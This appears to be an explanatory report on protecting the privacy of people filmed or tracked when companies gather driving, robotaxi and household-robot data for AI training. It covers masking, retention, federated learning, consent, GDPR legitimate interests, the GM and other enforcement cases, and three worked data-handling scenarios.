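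But the selected events may be the ones people most want to keep private, such as a collision that injures a cyclist. False triggers also upload ordinary moments. A company can usually change the triggers remotely, so it should log every change and how much extra footage resulted. Models also need to learn from some uneventful driving, so the developer will have to add a random sample.

### Limit time and access

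*Short retention* limits how much a single leak can expose. If a company collects the same amount of data every day, deleting it after 90 days instead of ten years cuts the stored amount about 40-fold. Deletion doesn't protect data that leaks on the day it's collected, or copies that remain with an annotation firm or on an engineer's laptop, so every copy, including backups, needs the same deadline.

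*Masking before annotation* hides faces from the people who label the footage, but they still see the rest of the scene. The blurring can also fail, as Sama's workers reported. The developer should measure recall, the share of faces the blurring catches, before sending footage to annotators, and give them a button for reporting an exposed face.

*Secure research environments* let people work with recordings without taking copies away. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute holds the SHRP2 data and shares less sensitive parts under license. Researchers who need the drivers' face video or exact routes have to work in a controlled facility and can take out only results. This prevents the uncontrolled copying that follows an open release. A researcher could still recognize a driver, and somebody has to check that the exported results don't identify anyone.

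For AI training, that check has to include the model, because a model trained inside the facility may have memorized some of the recordings, and exporting it can release them. The facility also needs enough computing power to train the model, which makes it more expensive than a room with a few screens.

*Contracts* can forbid recipients to identify people, as NVIDIA's license and the agreement for DriveDNA's restricted tier do. But they don't bind a thief, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of copies. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance per year of losing its copy, independently of the others. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one loss in a year is

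$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18,$$

or 18%. With 500 recipients it is more than 99%. A publisher can make contracts more effective by limiting the number of recipients, naming the people who may open the files and setting a deletion date. It can also make each copy slightly different, so that a leaked one shows where it came from.

### Train without sharing the footage

*Federated learning* keeps the recordings on the vehicle or robot. Google has trained the word suggestions on its phone keyboard this way. It works well there because users supply the right answer when they type the next word. Drivers similarly supply the right answer for steering, but nobody in the car labels pedestrians in the footage. A developer who needs such labels has to generate them in the car or obtain them from other footage.

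Federated learning keeps recordings on the device, so a single break-in at the company can't expose them all, but a thief or the buyer of a used car may still find them there. Training updates can also leak information, as the reconstruction experiments showed.

*Simulated or synthetic data* can replace some recordings, especially of situations too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a car. A scene built from scratch contains no real pedestrians, but one rebuilt from footage may keep clues to where it was filmed, as in Dash2Sim. A video generator may also reproduce people from its training data.

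Developers still need real footage to test whether a model trained in simulation works in the real world, but they can often use much less of it. A carmaker could pay volunteers to cross a closed street in different clothes, some with wheelchairs, crutches or strollers, and use that footage for the final tests. It would then have to check how well the model handles ordinary behavior that the volunteers don't reproduce.

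### Audits and deletion

An audit checks whether people follow these rules. The auditor can create a fictitious customer, record a few hours of data under that name and later request deletion. The auditor then searches every system, including the annotation firm's, for the recording. This tests the whole process from recording to deletion, but the auditor won't find a copy in a system that nobody mentioned.

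Such a test might have exposed one of the problems at General Motors (GM). Smalley (2026) reports in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* that state attorneys general allege GM wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that it wasn't monitoring them. GM later removed them from the program without telling them, but allegedly did not withdraw their data from the data brokers and insurers that had it.

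### Who can agree

Paid demonstrators and robot owners can consent before recording starts if they know what they are agreeing to, including who will look at the pictures. iRobot's testers weren't told who would see theirs. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sets a useful standard in its *Decision and Order* on GM. GM must tell customers what it collects, why, who receives it and how to withdraw consent, and must do so separately from the privacy policy. Each unrelated feature needs its own consent.

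A cleaner whose manager asks her to wear a head camera may worry about losing shifts if she refuses. Because of this pressure, European regulators seldom accept employees' consent as freely given. Employers can make it easier to refuse by offering the same work and pay without the camera.

A robot's owner can't consent to recording on behalf of a partner, a lodger or a babysitter. The developer can ask every adult in the household, but a plumber who comes for 20 minutes is unlikely to read a form. A more practical safeguard is to have the robot stop recording when a visitor arrives, and to let residents delete the last hour if it fails to stop.

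Pedestrians have no practical opportunity to agree at all, so anyone who films them needs another justification.

### When nobody can be asked

Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data without consent if it has a *legitimate interest*, needs the data for that purpose, and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. Those people have a right to be told about the processing and to object.

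The best argument for relying on this in street driving is that the people filmed benefit from safer cars. A dataset of consenting volunteers would contain few of the distracted, drunk or very young pedestrians cars have to avoid. Each passer-by is on camera for only a few seconds, and the developer has no reason to find out who they are.

A German case supports part of this argument. Orrick's *EU Enforcement Update* (2022) describes how Lower Saxony's data protection authority fined Volkswagen €1.1 million. Austrian police had stopped one of the company's test cars near Salzburg in 2019 and found it filming traffic to train a driving assistance system. According to Enforcement Tracker, the GDPR articles involved concern informing people, contracts with service providers, records of processing and advance risk assessments. The authority did not object to the test drives themselves.

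A notice on the car would have met the duty to inform better than no notice, but people see it only as the car films them. Small children can't read it, and most adults won't have time. Anyone who wants to object must then help the company find their footage. They can give the place and time, which avoids face recognition, but this works only if the company has kept a log of where the car was. The GDPR doesn't require a company to collect extra data just to identify someone who makes a request.

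The company must also show that it needs identifiable footage. If a model learns just as well from footage with filled-in faces, the company has no good reason to keep the originals. Footage of people entering a clinic or a mosque may fall under stricter rules for data about health and religion, and a legitimate interest isn't enough to satisfy those rules.

The European Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus would confirm that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests. It would also give people an unconditional right to object, but that right is of little use to someone who didn't notice the car recording them.

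Legitimate interests are a defensible legal basis for street footage that the developer masks, deletes promptly and keeps under its own control. They are a much weaker basis for an open release, because the publisher can't recall it, and for home recordings, because the developer can ask the residents for consent.

### Choosing technologies for a robotaxi ride

Developers can hide, encrypt or coarsen different parts of the same data, so they need a way to choose among these technologies. In *Lessons from a Robotaxi*, Al-Momani, Balenson and colleagues (2025) tried three published selection methods on a realistic robotaxi service. The researchers came from the University of Southern California, Ulm University, Bosch, Qualcomm and other organizations.

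*Robotaxis Keep Riders Safe, But What About Their Data?* (Lee, 2025) follows a customer through every phase: account creation, booking, vehicle assignment, the ride, payment and the analysis afterward. It lists the data collected in each phase, including names, card details, locations, sensor recordings and cabin sound. It then uses each method to look for suitable protections.

None of the three methods produced an adequate selection of safeguards, although each had worked on simple cases chosen by its developers. Some oversimplified the conditions under which a technology can be used. Others considered one threat at a time, and many missed how a protection in one part of the system affects the rest.

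Encrypting a robotaxi booking achieves little if the company stores the customer's pickup address, video and payment record together. *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (2025) describes EPRide, in which customers send encrypted requests and taxis regularly send encrypted positions. The server can do calculations on this data without decrypting it, so it can find a nearby taxi without learning where anyone is. But the chosen robotaxi still needs the pickup address, its cameras film the customer getting in, and the payment record contains a name and a time.

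The researchers also tried their own approach, based on computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman's eight general privacy strategies, such as minimizing data and keeping different kinds of data apart. It worked better, but only because they could draw on their expertise, so an ordinary engineering team might not get the same result. The study covers one service, and the researchers judged their own approach as well as the others, so it is better evidence that the methods have gaps than that any one of them is the right choice. Dagstuhl, a German computer science center, is planning a seminar on the same problem and describes it as unsolved.

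A developer can still use the study's list of phases to record, for each kind of data, who needs it in each phase and what remains visible in the next. Every added technology also has drawbacks. Al-Momani mentions that the extra computation causes slight delays for customers.

### What the GM cases required

From 2016 to 2024, GM enrolled millions of drivers in Smart Driver, a program that tracked their driving. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026), GM had promised not to share the data with insurers without permission. It sold the data to brokers anyway, and some drivers ended up paying higher premiums.

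The FTC finalized its order against GM in January 2026. For five years, GM may not give driving or location data to consumer reporting agencies, which include such brokers. For the order's 20-year term, GM needs consent to collect, use or share the data, with some exceptions. It must also publish a retention schedule that gives a purpose and a deletion deadline for each type of data.

An exception important to AI developers lets GM use driving data without consent for research or to improve and develop products. GM may also keep old data if they are necessary for those purposes. It may share only de-identified data with third parties for this work, which excludes data linked to a vehicle identification number. However, the order doesn't count a contractor that works solely on GM's instructions as a third party, so an annotation firm could receive identifiable data.

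The order also leaves out much of what a car records. It covers location and a list of events such as hard braking, late-night driving and seat belt use, but doesn't mention steering angles or camera video. Video that shows where a car was could arguably count as location data. The order doesn't cover vehicles owned by businesses or rental companies.

Locations are exempt if they are accurate only to within a radius of 1,850 feet (564 meters). That circle has only about four times the area of a cell in YJMob100K, where two known points singled out almost everyone. The exemption may therefore hide a person's address but not their routine.

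The order can't retrieve the data GM has already sold. GM must ask the recipients to delete it and can't share more with them until they confirm receiving the request, but they don't have to confirm that they deleted anything. In its replies to public comments, the FTC (2026) noted that drivers can still send their data directly to an insurer for a discount.

California settled with GM in May 2026 for $12.75 million. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) calls it the state's first case to enforce data minimization, the rule that a company may keep and use only what it needs for its stated purpose. GM had kept data from its OnStar service long after it needed them for that service, then sold them. GM must delete the retained data within 180 days unless customers consent, "except for certain limited internal uses". It must also assess OnStar's privacy risks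 and report the results to the authorities.

In *California Announces Largest CCPA Penalty to Date*, the law firm Akin advises companies to review and update their privacy disclosures before using old data for AI. A developer with an archive from another service therefore shouldn't assume that having collected it lawfully is enough to use it for AI.

In October, 36 states settled with GM for $220 million. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million, so the settlement comes to about $21 each. But the total is about 11 times what GM reportedly earned from selling data to the two main brokers. The settlement requires GM to obtain consent, collect less data, have its privacy program assessed internally and externally, and better train dealers, who had received bonuses for enrolling customers. Texas is still pursuing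 its own case.

### Opt-outs and what enforcement has missed

California's privacy regulator has also fined companies for making it hard to opt out of the sale or sharing of data. CalPrivacy's *Ford to Change Practices, Pay Fine for Adding Unnecessary Friction* (2026) reports that Ford didn't process opt-out requests until customers had verified their email addresses. Ford must pay $375,703, simplify the process and audit the trackers on its website. The regulator fined Honda $632,500 in 2025. Smalley's *California fines Hertz $1.5 million for breaking state data privacy law* (2026) reports that it fined the rental company Hertz $1.55 million in November 2026 for, among other things, not processing automatic opt-out signals from customers' browsers.

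An easier opt-out helps customers who know about the data and have an account. It doesn't limit what the company keeps for its own training, and it doesn't let pedestrians find out whether a car filmed them. Of these cases, only Volkswagen's involved street video.

Researchers from Northeastern University and Consumer Reports found that 19 of 21 major carmakers collected customers' private data and shared them widely (reported in Smalley, 2026, *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says*). Seven of the 30 car apps the researchers examined sent a name, email address, precise location or similar detail to at least one outside company. A developer can't assume its own practices are safe because it hasn't been fined.

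### Three decisions

The right combination of safeguards depends on who needs the data and why. The table shows combinations for a street-driving dataset for universities, home-robot video that needs labeling, and ten years of signals from a fleet of cars.

| Safeguard | Main remaining risk | Street dataset | Household video | Fleet telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting less, filtering on the device | Missed faces, and clues nobody thought to remove | Mask in the car, then again on the server | Stop when visitors arrive | Leave out locations |
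| Uploading selected events | Events may show people at their worst moments | Short, separate clips | Only the tasks the robot is learning | Faults, plus regular summaries |
| Short retention | Forgotten copies | Delete originals after final checks | Delete the firm's copy after each job | Delete raw signals after 90 days |
| Masking before annotation | The rest of the scene | Faces, plates and company names | Faces, windows, screens and paper | No pictures to mask |
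| Secure environment | Insiders and exported models | For tests on withheld clips | Viewing without downloads | For raw signals |
| Contracts | Thieves and careless recipients | Named users and an end date | No other use or subcontracting | No link back to the owner |
| Federated learning | Leaks from updates or the device | Doesn't give universities a dataset | Possible for movements, less so for labels | Possible for a battery model |
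| Simulated or synthetic data | Unrealistic scenes or memorized people | For the open part of the release | For training annotators | For testing software |
| Audits and deletion | Copies outside the company's reach | Send recipients a list of withdrawn clips | Follow a test recording | Review each data type every year |

#### Publishing a street-driving dataset

Suppose a carmaker wants universities to use 5,000 masked 20-second clips, about 28 hours in total, to improve pedestrian detection. In a test, friends and colleagues recognized 12 of 60 volunteers, so the carmaker can't call the clips anonymous.

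An organization whose clips stay identifiable should not release them under an open license. It can give them to a limited number of universities for two years, and openly publish simulated scenes built on invented streets. Before sharing the real clips, it removes any filmed outside clinics, shelters, schools and places of worship. It also keeps some clips on its own server, where researchers can submit a detector and receive only a score. If that server is enough for most projects, fewer universities will need copies.

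Restricted access may make it harder for small laboratories and independent critics to check the carmaker's results. The company can reduce this difficulty by making access free and publishing its criteria for granting it. A student at one of the universities may still recognize the woman with the crutch, but her clip won't be available to everyone indefinitely.

#### Sending household video to an annotation firm

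A home robot has recorded for an hour in a kitchen, and its developer needs annotators to outline the mugs, drawers and handles. The residents have agreed and have been told that annotators will see parts of the recording.

Annotators can work from one frame every five seconds, which gives them 720 pictures instead of the video's 108,000. The developer first deletes any passages with children or visitors, then covers faces, windows, screens and paper. It divides the remaining frames among several annotators so that none of them sees the household's whole morning. If training the robot also requires labels for movement, such as a hand grasping a mug, the developer can send two-second clips cropped to the hands.

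The annotators work in a room without phones and use a viewer that doesn't allow downloads. A contract forbids the annotation firm to use the pictures for anything but labeling, and the developer checks the access logs. Frames that are too heavily masked to label go to a few of the developer's own employees.

An annotator may still see medicine on the counter or recognize the kitchen, and a determined annotator can remember or draw what they saw. If the residents aren't comfortable with that, the developer should label their footage in-house or leave it out.

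#### Keeping fleet telemetry for ten years

A carmaker wants to learn how its batteries age. It stores the speed, pedal, steering, location and battery readings of 100,000 cars under their vehicle identification numbers, and would like to keep everything for ten years.

The battery study needs to follow each car, but not its driver. Ten readings a second for an hour a day add up to about 131 million per signal over ten years. A monthly summary of battery capacity, temperature and charging needs only 120 entries per car over the same period. The carmaker can compute the summaries, store them without locations and delete the raw signals after 90 days. Monthly summaries are better than daily ones, which would show when an owner was away.

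Each car needs a code that stays the same for ten years. If the carmaker keeps a table that links the codes to identification numbers, the data are pseudonymized, and the FTC's order wouldn't treat them as de-identified. The carmaker could delete the table once the study no longer needs new readings. Even then, someone with a car's service records might still recognize its battery history.

Crash investigations and warranty claims may justify keeping some raw signals for longer. The carmaker should store those signals separately, with their own deletion deadline, and not keep the whole fleet's data for these purposes. If it relies on consent, it also has to get the new owner's consent when a car is sold, because the previous owner can't agree for them.
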